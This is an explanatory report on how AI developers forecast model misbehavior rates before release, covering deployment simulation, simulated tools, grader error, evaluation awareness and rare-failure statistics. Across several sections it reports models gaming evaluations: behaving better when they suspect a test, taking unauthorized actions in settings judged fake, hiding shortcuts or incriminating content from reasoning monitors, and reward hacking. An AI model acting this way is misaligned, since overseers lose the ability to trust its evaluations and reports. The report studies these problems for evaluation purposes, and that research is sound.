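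The test setting caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but with a perfect copy of the real product, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The setting alone must therefore have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated the test replies differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

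OpenAI treats this as good news because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. That seems right for the launches it studied, but those models were all released in the same product within about seven months, and people probably used them in much the same way. The paper warns against assuming that the method would still work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

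OpenAI encountered such a change soon afterward. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Conversations with a model that can't work for long would probably have contained few of the situations in which these failures arose.

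Misbehavior rates also change while the model stays the same. In the typical category, weekly rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation may come from adjustments OpenAI makes, such as new standing instructions to the model. The researchers suggest sampling the most recent conversations. For GPT-5.4, they had used conversations from December 11 to January 31, so the newest was 40 days old when they began counting outcomes on March 12.

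### Simulating tools

Copying the real setting is hardest when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. The files may have changed since the original task. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They used a second language model, GPT-5.4, to simulate the tools' responses. For example, if GPT-5.5 tried to open a file, GPT-5.4 generated the computer's response.

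A language model does this badly from the conversation alone, so the researchers gave it other sources of information. It could look up what the tools had returned in the original task, including temporary failures, which matter because unexpected errors often trigger misbehavior. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and use read-only access to some network services.

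To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulation can fool a judge and still produce the wrong misbehavior rates. For example, a simulated file might look ordinary but lack the password that would have led the model to misbehave. The more useful check was to simulate GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, where the true rates were known. OpenAI says the simulated and real rates agreed, "just about, within error bars". The simulation then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The study does not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's actual behavior.

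The digital bank Nubank uses a related method for its customer-service agents, with simulated customers instead of replayed conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a test version of the agent that sees the same tool descriptions as the live one but gets invented responses from any tool that would change an account. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The bank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try on customers, then uses live results to choose which to deploy. It doesn't expect the simulation to reproduce real use perfectly, so its experience supports using simulated tools to find faults, but not to forecast how often they will occur.

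### Using public conversations

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts by repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. The average factor error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

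WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict how often released models misbehave better than one might expect. About two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* added two older models to the comparison and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat rates and the real ones. The old conversations even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

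The range of error is wide, however. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. An auditor who forecast 10 incidents per 100,000 could rule out a real rate of 1,000 per 100,000, but not 100.

Forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, so old chats are a poor guide to how modern agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these six were about 37 times those in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6.

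Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private written reasoning, which the graders relied on for the honesty categories. In the main study, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error in those categories from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. But it became much harder to judge whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, because everyone can run the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates its own scenarios (rank correlation 0.97 for the 11 models in both rankings). They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model. No one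 has checked the ranking against how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use, because those companies' conversations are private.

### One grader for both measurements

In the main study, a version of GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. This makes the two rates comparable, but comparing them can't reveal mistakes the grader makes in both sets. If the grader misses half of all hateful replies, it halves both the forecast and the measured rate, so the forecast can look accurate even though both numbers are too low.

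Grading errors that affect both the simulated and the real rates can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the simulated model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies and the real one 30 times, so the forecast is off by a factor of three. If the grader catches 80% of the misbehavior and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless replies, it adds about 50 false alarms per 100,000 replies to each rate. The measured rates are then 58 and 74, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3. Such errors could make both the simulation and the previous-rate baseline look more accurate than they are, especially for rare misbehavior, so they don't explain why the simulation failed to beat the baseline.

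OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues say the graders may still be imperfect. A stricter check would have people grade a random sample of both sets of replies, including replies the graders had passed.

Some of the categories also depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model's claim is untrue. If a later model stopped including such indications in its reasoning, its measured rate of fabrication would fall both in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would then score well even though users received as many falsehoods as before.

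Even with a perfect grader, the forecast would cover only the model's behavior. The rate of 32.1 per 100,000 for emotional reliance counts replies that encourage dependence, not people who became dependent. In the harm formula, deployment simulation estimates the chance of bad behavior and uses past conversations to approximate the mix of uses. It doesn't estimate how many conversations there will be, or how often and how badly a bad reply hurts someone. OpenAI says it also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

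### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has kept using the method, and *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists it among the company's ways of measuring how models behave. The most detailed later forecast is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. A monitor then checked for serious misbehavior, which OpenAI defines as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

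The monitor raised 34 such flags for Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 it raised for Sol. If the flags are independent, counts this small are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

Both models did the same tasks in the same simulated setting, so any fault in the setting that affected them equally would cancel out of the ratio. But some faults may have affected one model more than the other. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The simulated tools were also less convincing than in the earlier study, and fooled the judge 42.6% of the time.

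The drop may also be partly due to misbehavior that the monitor did not detect. The monitor detected misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because Astra also did better than Sol in several tests of its actions.

The Astra forecast has no published outcome yet. OpenAI revised the system card several times in September, but none of the listed changes compares the forecast with the misbehavior seen after release. The company presents the forecast as one more signal about the risk of using the model internally, and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. GPT-5.4 is so far the only launch for which OpenAI has published both a blind forecast and the outcome.

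No independent group seems to have replicated the study on real traffic, which would require access to a developer's private user conversations. The closest thing to an outside check on the measurements is the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026. Transluce, which researches AI behavior, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior. It plans to report to the public as well as to OpenAI.

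OpenAI has also begun to compare its other safety tests with real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests understated how safe the models were.

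## When being tested changes the result

Measurement reactivity, a change in behavior caused by measuring it, affects purchase surveys and AI tests differently. Asking people whether they plan to buy a car can change whether they later buy one, which can distort the purchases that researchers compare with their forecast. Testing a model can change what it does during the test, which can distort the forecast itself. The test doesn't change what the model does afterward unless someone trains it on the results.

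### Surveyed and unsurveyed customers

Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) studied how well intentions predict the purchases of people who were not surveyed. They used surveyed customers to find how intentions relate to facts available for everyone, such as past purchases. From those facts they estimated intentions for both the surveyed customers and a similar unsurveyed group, then checked how closely the estimates matched what each group bought.

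Across three large field studies, the correlation between intentions and purchases was on average 58% greater among surveyed customers than among those not surveyed. Squaring the correlations shows that intentions explained about two and a half times as much of the variation in purchases. Stating an intention makes people more likely to act on it, an effect the researchers call self-generated validity.

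Surveying customers can make the correlation between intending to buy and buying much stronger, even if total sales barely change. Suppose 40% of customers intend to buy a product. Without a survey, 30% of those customers and 10% of the others buy it, which is 18% of all customers. With a survey, the shares are 38% and 6% respectively, which is 18.8% of all customers. The correlation rises from 0.26 to 0.40, close to the average increase in the three studies.

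The company now has conversion rates of 38% for people who intend to buy and 6% for those who don't, and both are wrong for people who weren't surveyed. Its forecasts can be too high or too low, depending on how many people intend to buy. If 80% intend to buy its next product, it will forecast that 31.6% will buy, when the true figure is 26%. If only 10% intend to buy, it will forecast 9.2%, when the true figure is 12%.

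A forecasting method validated only on surveyed people therefore looks more accurate than it is. Many conversion rates have this problem because researchers calculate them by following up with the people they surveyed. A company with sales records can easily fix this by leaving a random group of customers out of the survey and checking the forecast against what that group buys.

### Recognizing a test

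An unsurveyed comparison group doesn't help with AI, because the distortion happens inside the test. Discussions of evaluation awareness often conflate three claims: that a model could tell a test from real use, that it does so without prompting, and that it then behaves differently. A model may be able to tell the difference but not do so unprompted, or it may do so unprompted and still behave the same way.

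Williams and colleagues measured the first two for GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts of the model in real conversations, simulated ones (replays of real conversations) and traditional tests. They then gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it showed real use or a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it had raised this question unprompted.

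| Transcripts | Detector labeled it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
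| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

(Scheming means covertly working against the people in charge. Reward hacking means getting a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task.)

On every traditional test, including two not in the table, the detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as questions phrased like those on an exam. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests did resemble them, because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

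These figures show that GPT-5.2 could recognize a test when asked to look for one, but not that it was thinking about tests while it worked. On the mathematics problems, the detector was almost always right, yet grading or oversight came up in the model's reasoning in only 1.46% of cases.

Nearly all the mentions behind the 26.80% for scheming tests came from one group of tests, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That group produced about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.68% of them. In eight of the other 14 groups, the model never mentioned being tested.

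A model can also treat a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic looks for this with software that translates activity inside the model into ordinary language. The company releases its largest models in two forms, Fable for the public and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos, for vetted users. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives the model a high score for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

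A high score means the translated activity links the awareness to a concrete choice the model made, so these figures are also relevant to the third claim. But a model, not a person, assigns the scores, and they don't show whether the awareness made the choice better or worse. In cheema's view, the system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, and its confusing wording leaves even the prevalence unclear.

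### How much behavior changes

Developers have said little about how much being tested changes a model's behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model could largely distinguish internally between tests and real use, but that this had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects."

A small independent experiment on a newer model found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model just after its release on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

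This comparison is better evidence about cause than any count of what models write, because the two sets of runs differed only in that sentence. But it used only one task, and peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it work that out. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, the 34% could understate how often it would cheat in real use.

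The distortion may also affect which model looks best. On a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, about 30%. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its grading, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw, and peralice tentatively concluded that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about equally often. If that is right, the tempting tasks made Fable 5.2 look much more honest than Opus 5.5 when the two are about equally honest.

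Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals associated with being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. So the usual tests may have made the model look safer on misuse than it was, without much affecting the other results. However, altering a model's internals can have side effects, and the results don't all fit this explanation, since more awareness generally went with more misaligned behavior across six such interventions.

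A model may behave worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real. For its system card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic examined transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test, and it behaved well without mentioning this. In others, the activity indicated that the model considered the setting fake, and it complied with a request it should have refused or took an action nobody had authorized. Because Anthropic examined only transcripts that had already been flagged, they can't be used to estimate how common either pattern is. Anthropic now also scores models on how readily they take severely harmful actions after deciding that a setting isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less than Mythos 5.

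Evaluation awareness can make a test result too good or too bad. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in tests than in real use, although the common worry is that models behave well only when someone is checking.

### Whether a correction factor could work

Suppose that a model treats some of its test runs as tests and the rest as real use, and that the test is otherwise a fair sample of real situations. Then:

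test rate = true rate × (1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the share of runs that the model treats as a test, and m is its misbehavior rate in those runs divided by its rate in the other runs. A developer can recover the true rate by multiplying the test rate by a correction factor, which is 1 divided by the expression in parentheses. The table gives this factor for several invented values of a and m.

| Share of runs treated as a test (a) | Misbehaves a fifth as often (m = 0.2) | No change (m = 1) | Misbehaves twice as often (m = 2) |
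|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the middle column, awareness doesn't bias the result, even if the model recognizes nine tests in ten. The recognition rate alone is therefore not enough to correct a result. A developer that knows only that a is 90% doesn't know whether to multiply its result by 3.57 or cut it roughly in half.

Market researchers would estimate the factor from earlier products. With AI, this fails if a or m differs much between models, and peralice's figures suggest that m can. Suppose the rates without the extra sentence are the true ones and both models believed the sentence every time. The factor for Fable 5.1 is then 57 ÷ 53, or about 1.08. A tester who applied it to Fable 5.2's result of 7% would forecast 7.5%, but the true rate would be 34%. Anthropic released the two models about ten weeks apart, so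 it would be hard to find a closer model to estimate the factor from.

Test awareness doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next either. Williams and colleagues found that in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in a test 10.3 times per 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 times for the later GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's later simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspicion more than three times as often as the model before it.

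The distortion also varies between tests of the same model. Williams and colleagues used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how much GPT-5.2's reasoning about grading and oversight influenced its decisions. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 50.5 in the scheming tests, 9.47 on SWE-Bench and 0.25 on the mathematics problems. The exact values deserve little weight because they are a language model's judgments, but a single correction factor is unlikely to fit all four sets of tests.

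A more promising approach is to estimate the distortion separately for each model and test. The market-research system ASSESSOR similarly calibrates each study using its participants' past purchases. A developer could estimate a from the model's internal activity, and m by running the same test with and without a statement that it is a test, or with the internal signals suppressed. This requires no data from earlier models, but it does require enough runs in which the model does not suspect it is being tested, and some tests may produce very few.

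Anthropic faced that problem in 2025 with a set of tests that put models in extreme situations, such as an opportunity to commit blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation for not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had shown many clear signs of recognizing all three scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that it usually recognized them even when its output didn't mention it. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real situations. Withholding the full results was reasonable, because without a record of how models behave when they have a real opportunity for blackmail, nobody could check a correction.

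For ordinary use, a developer can avoid much of the distortion by making the test resemble real conversations, as deployment simulation does. That method predicted that GPT-5.4 would write about being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 responses, close to the observed 2.2.

### When training changes the measure

Many of these measurements rely on a model's written reasoning, which training can make less informative. Google found an example in one of its own training runs, a small one that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning.

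According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over that run, but solutions with features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that a batch of solutions contained 100 shortcuts at the start of training and, taking the 26% increase at face value, 126 at the end. Despite this increase, a monitor that counted only the shortcuts the model wrote about would show a 10% improvement, from about 89 to 80. One that counted telltale words would show a 61% improvement.

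Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty, rather than training alone, caused the decline. With only two runs, the comparison is better evidence that the effect can happen than of how large it usually is. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

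A correction factor would have gone out of date within this one run. To estimate the total number of shortcuts from the number mentioned, a developer would have had to multiply by 1.13 at the start and by 1.57 at the end. A developer who kept using the starting factor would have undercounted the shortcuts by more than a quarter by the end.

The same problem affects counts of how often models mention being tested. If the next model mentions it half as often, it may suspect a test half as often, or it may suspect one just as often but write about it less. Models also differ in how well they can control the content of their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

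## Failures too rare to appear in a test

Deployment simulation estimates misbehavior rates by counting failures in a sample, so the sample has to contain some. Most of the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI tracked occurred between a few and a few hundred times per 100,000 replies, so a large sample contains many examples. A catastrophic failure might happen once in 10 million conversations. A test of any practical size will probably contain none, and the developer then has to work out what a count of zero implies about the true rate.

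Sales forecasters rarely face this problem, because total sales come from many buyers and a few extreme ones hardly change the total. If a survey misses 0.1% of shoppers who each buy ten times as much as everyone else, the sales forecast will be about 1% too low. But if a safety test misses the 0.1% of conversations where all the catastrophic failures happen, the forecast for those failures will be zero. Missing a few conversations hardly changes the forecast for common failures, but a handful of conversations may account for most of the harm from rare and severe ones.

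Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models with good test scores can differ greatly in how often they produce rare failures. On a 500-question test, a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 61% chance of a perfect score, and one that is right 99.999% of the time has a 99.5% chance. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of which model produced it. Over 100 million tasks, the first model would fail about 100,000 times and the second about 1,000 times.

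### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations and testers run n independent ones. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. The result is a 95% upper bound: if the true rate were 3/n or higher, the test would come out clean at most 5% of the time. (That is different from a 95% probability that the rate is lower, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.)

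If there are no failures in a million test conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 300 failures a day. Real services can be this busy. ChatGPT handles 18 billion messages a week, or more than 2.5 billion a day.

The same reasoning gives the chance that a test will catch a failure of known frequency. Williams and colleagues use the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, and a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears at least once is:

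1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about ten times a day after release if the system handled 100 million conversations a day. Testers would need to run about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Discovering a new kind of failure is even harder, because someone has to notice it. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, they assumed they would recognize any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, finding no new kinds ruled out only those that occur more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A kind just below that limit would occur about 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

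### What a clean red-team result proves

If red-teamers make n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can claim with 95% confidence that attempts of the same kind, scored the same way, succeed less than about 3/n of the time. If all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.57%. Kaur argues that developers should publish this upper bound instead of reporting that they observed no harmful outputs.

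A developer may want to claim more, for instance that a new model fails half as often as an old one. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by:

((1 − lower rate) ÷ (1 − higher rate))^n

With 520 prompts, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 0.5% and 1%, which is strong evidence, but only by a factor of 1.3 if the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of independent trials a developer needs.

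| Claim from a clean result | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model failing at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold toward half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to support both claims at a failure rate of 1%, but neither at 0.1%.

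A single failure may be weak evidence of how often a model fails. In a test of 520 prompts, a failure rate of 1% should produce about five failures and a rate of 0.5% about three, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. But if testers can reproduce that failure, they have proved that the model is capable of it, while no number of trials without a failure can prove that it isn't.

The trials also have to be independent. Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation tends to refuse the others. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

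An expert who makes 100 attempts, adapting each to the model's last answer, has run one trial. By the exact formula, one trial without a failure leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Such a campaign can still be good evidence if testers know how often it succeeds against unsafe and acceptable models. If it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it succeeds 85% of the time against the acceptable model too, an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers have to run the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports that rate.

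Even a large, independent, clean test cannot establish an upper limit on failures after release unless its prompts resemble what users will type. Kaur found that prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

### Oversampling and reweighting

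Red-teaming alone can't give a failure rate because, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, its prompts no longer have their natural frequencies. Testers can recover the rate if they know how much they oversampled each kind of conversation. They give each failure a weight and average over all n test conversations:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of (share of that kind of conversation in real use ÷ its share in the test)

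Suppose 0.1% of conversations are about explosives, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of these and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is one in a million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations includes about 100 on explosives and will probably contain no failures. If testers instead make half the sample about explosives, they can expect 50 failures. To correct for the oversampling, they weight each failure by 0.1% ÷ 50%, or 0.002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002 ÷ 100,000, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

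This precision covers only the conversations that the testers thought were risky. The other 50,000 produced no failures, and by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 60 in a million. The testers therefore know only that the overall rate is probably between about one and 61 in a million. Wu and Hilton note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that in the extreme case, where failing inputs are hard to find at all, the reweighted estimate is likely to be zero.

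Testers can also ask a model the same question many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse a question 9,999 times and give a harmful answer once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

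To avoid drawing so many answers, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful ones more common. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

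Another approach is to make the failure common, measure it, and extrapolate back to the original model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does this by gradually reversing the effect of a model's safety training. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. For longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways, estimates from reweighting were sometimes far off because the altered model did not always fail in the same ways as the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) describes a similar method.

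These shortcuts all require access to the model's internals or to the probabilities it assigns to each word. Outside auditors of commercial models often lack this access. The shortcuts estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, but a developer still has to find out how often users will send such prompts.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from a test in which none may have occurred. They use the prompts that came closest to causing one. The method has five steps:

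1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This can be far below 1% and still be measurable, because testers can often calculate the probability of a particular answer directly.
2. Turn each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of prompts reach each one. Of 1,000 prompts, one in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
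4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The largest value in a big sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, this line is straight at the top end.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

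In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^−8 probability of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts would learn that wider use will probably include a prompt that causes a failure about one time in ten.

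Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using prompts that another model had written to extract information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

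A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise for a release decision, but it is more useful than a test that finds no failures. The main experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence and left out other wordings of the same information. A smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term had an average error of a factor of 1.5. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of ChatGPT messages requires more than six.

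The method did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when the line bends upward beyond the test data, or when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test. Jones and colleagues generated all their prompts for a given question from the same instructions, which may have made such gaps less likely.

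In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum had a model guard a password against attacks, including a rare type that their small test sets usually lacked. Using past errors to correct the forecasts, much as marketers do, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of six. Retraining the model so that its worst failures fell closer to the line reduced it by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so testers should also check it with measures not used in the training.

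### Where both methods fail

Reweighting assumes that testers know how common each kind of conversation will be, and extrapolation assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. People who deliberately search for failures violate both assumptions. Someone with a prompt that works on average once in 10,000 tries can send it 10,000 times, for a 63% chance of at least one success, or look for better wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries. For the ordinary paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, out of 25, the estimate was 19%. If someone posts the successful wording online, a kind of conversation that was almost absent from past records can become common within a day.

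As with OpenAI's model for long tasks, old conversations probably contain few of the situations in which new product features cause failures. Testers then have little or nothing to oversample, and the highest scores in the old data don't help predict these failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting would not be enough and recommend other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose a fault in a search tool makes a model fail in 1% of conversations, but only on one day in 1,000. The average failure rate is one in 100,000, so a million independent conversations would contain about ten failures. But if testers draw their million from 50 days of records, there is a 95% chance that none of those days has the fault and the test finds no failures. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of three in a million, less than a third of the true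 average. Drawing more conversations from the same 50 days would not reveal the fault. When it occurs, a service with 100 million conversations a day has a million failures in one day.

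## Whether test scores and user studies predict people's results

The harm from a model's bad answers depends on what people do with them as well as how often they occur. The harm formula accounts for this with its last factor, the chance that bad behavior hurts someone. People's actions also limit how much good a model can do, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient who ignores it. A developer can try to predict people's results from the model's test scores or from a study in which people use the model.

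### Medical advice

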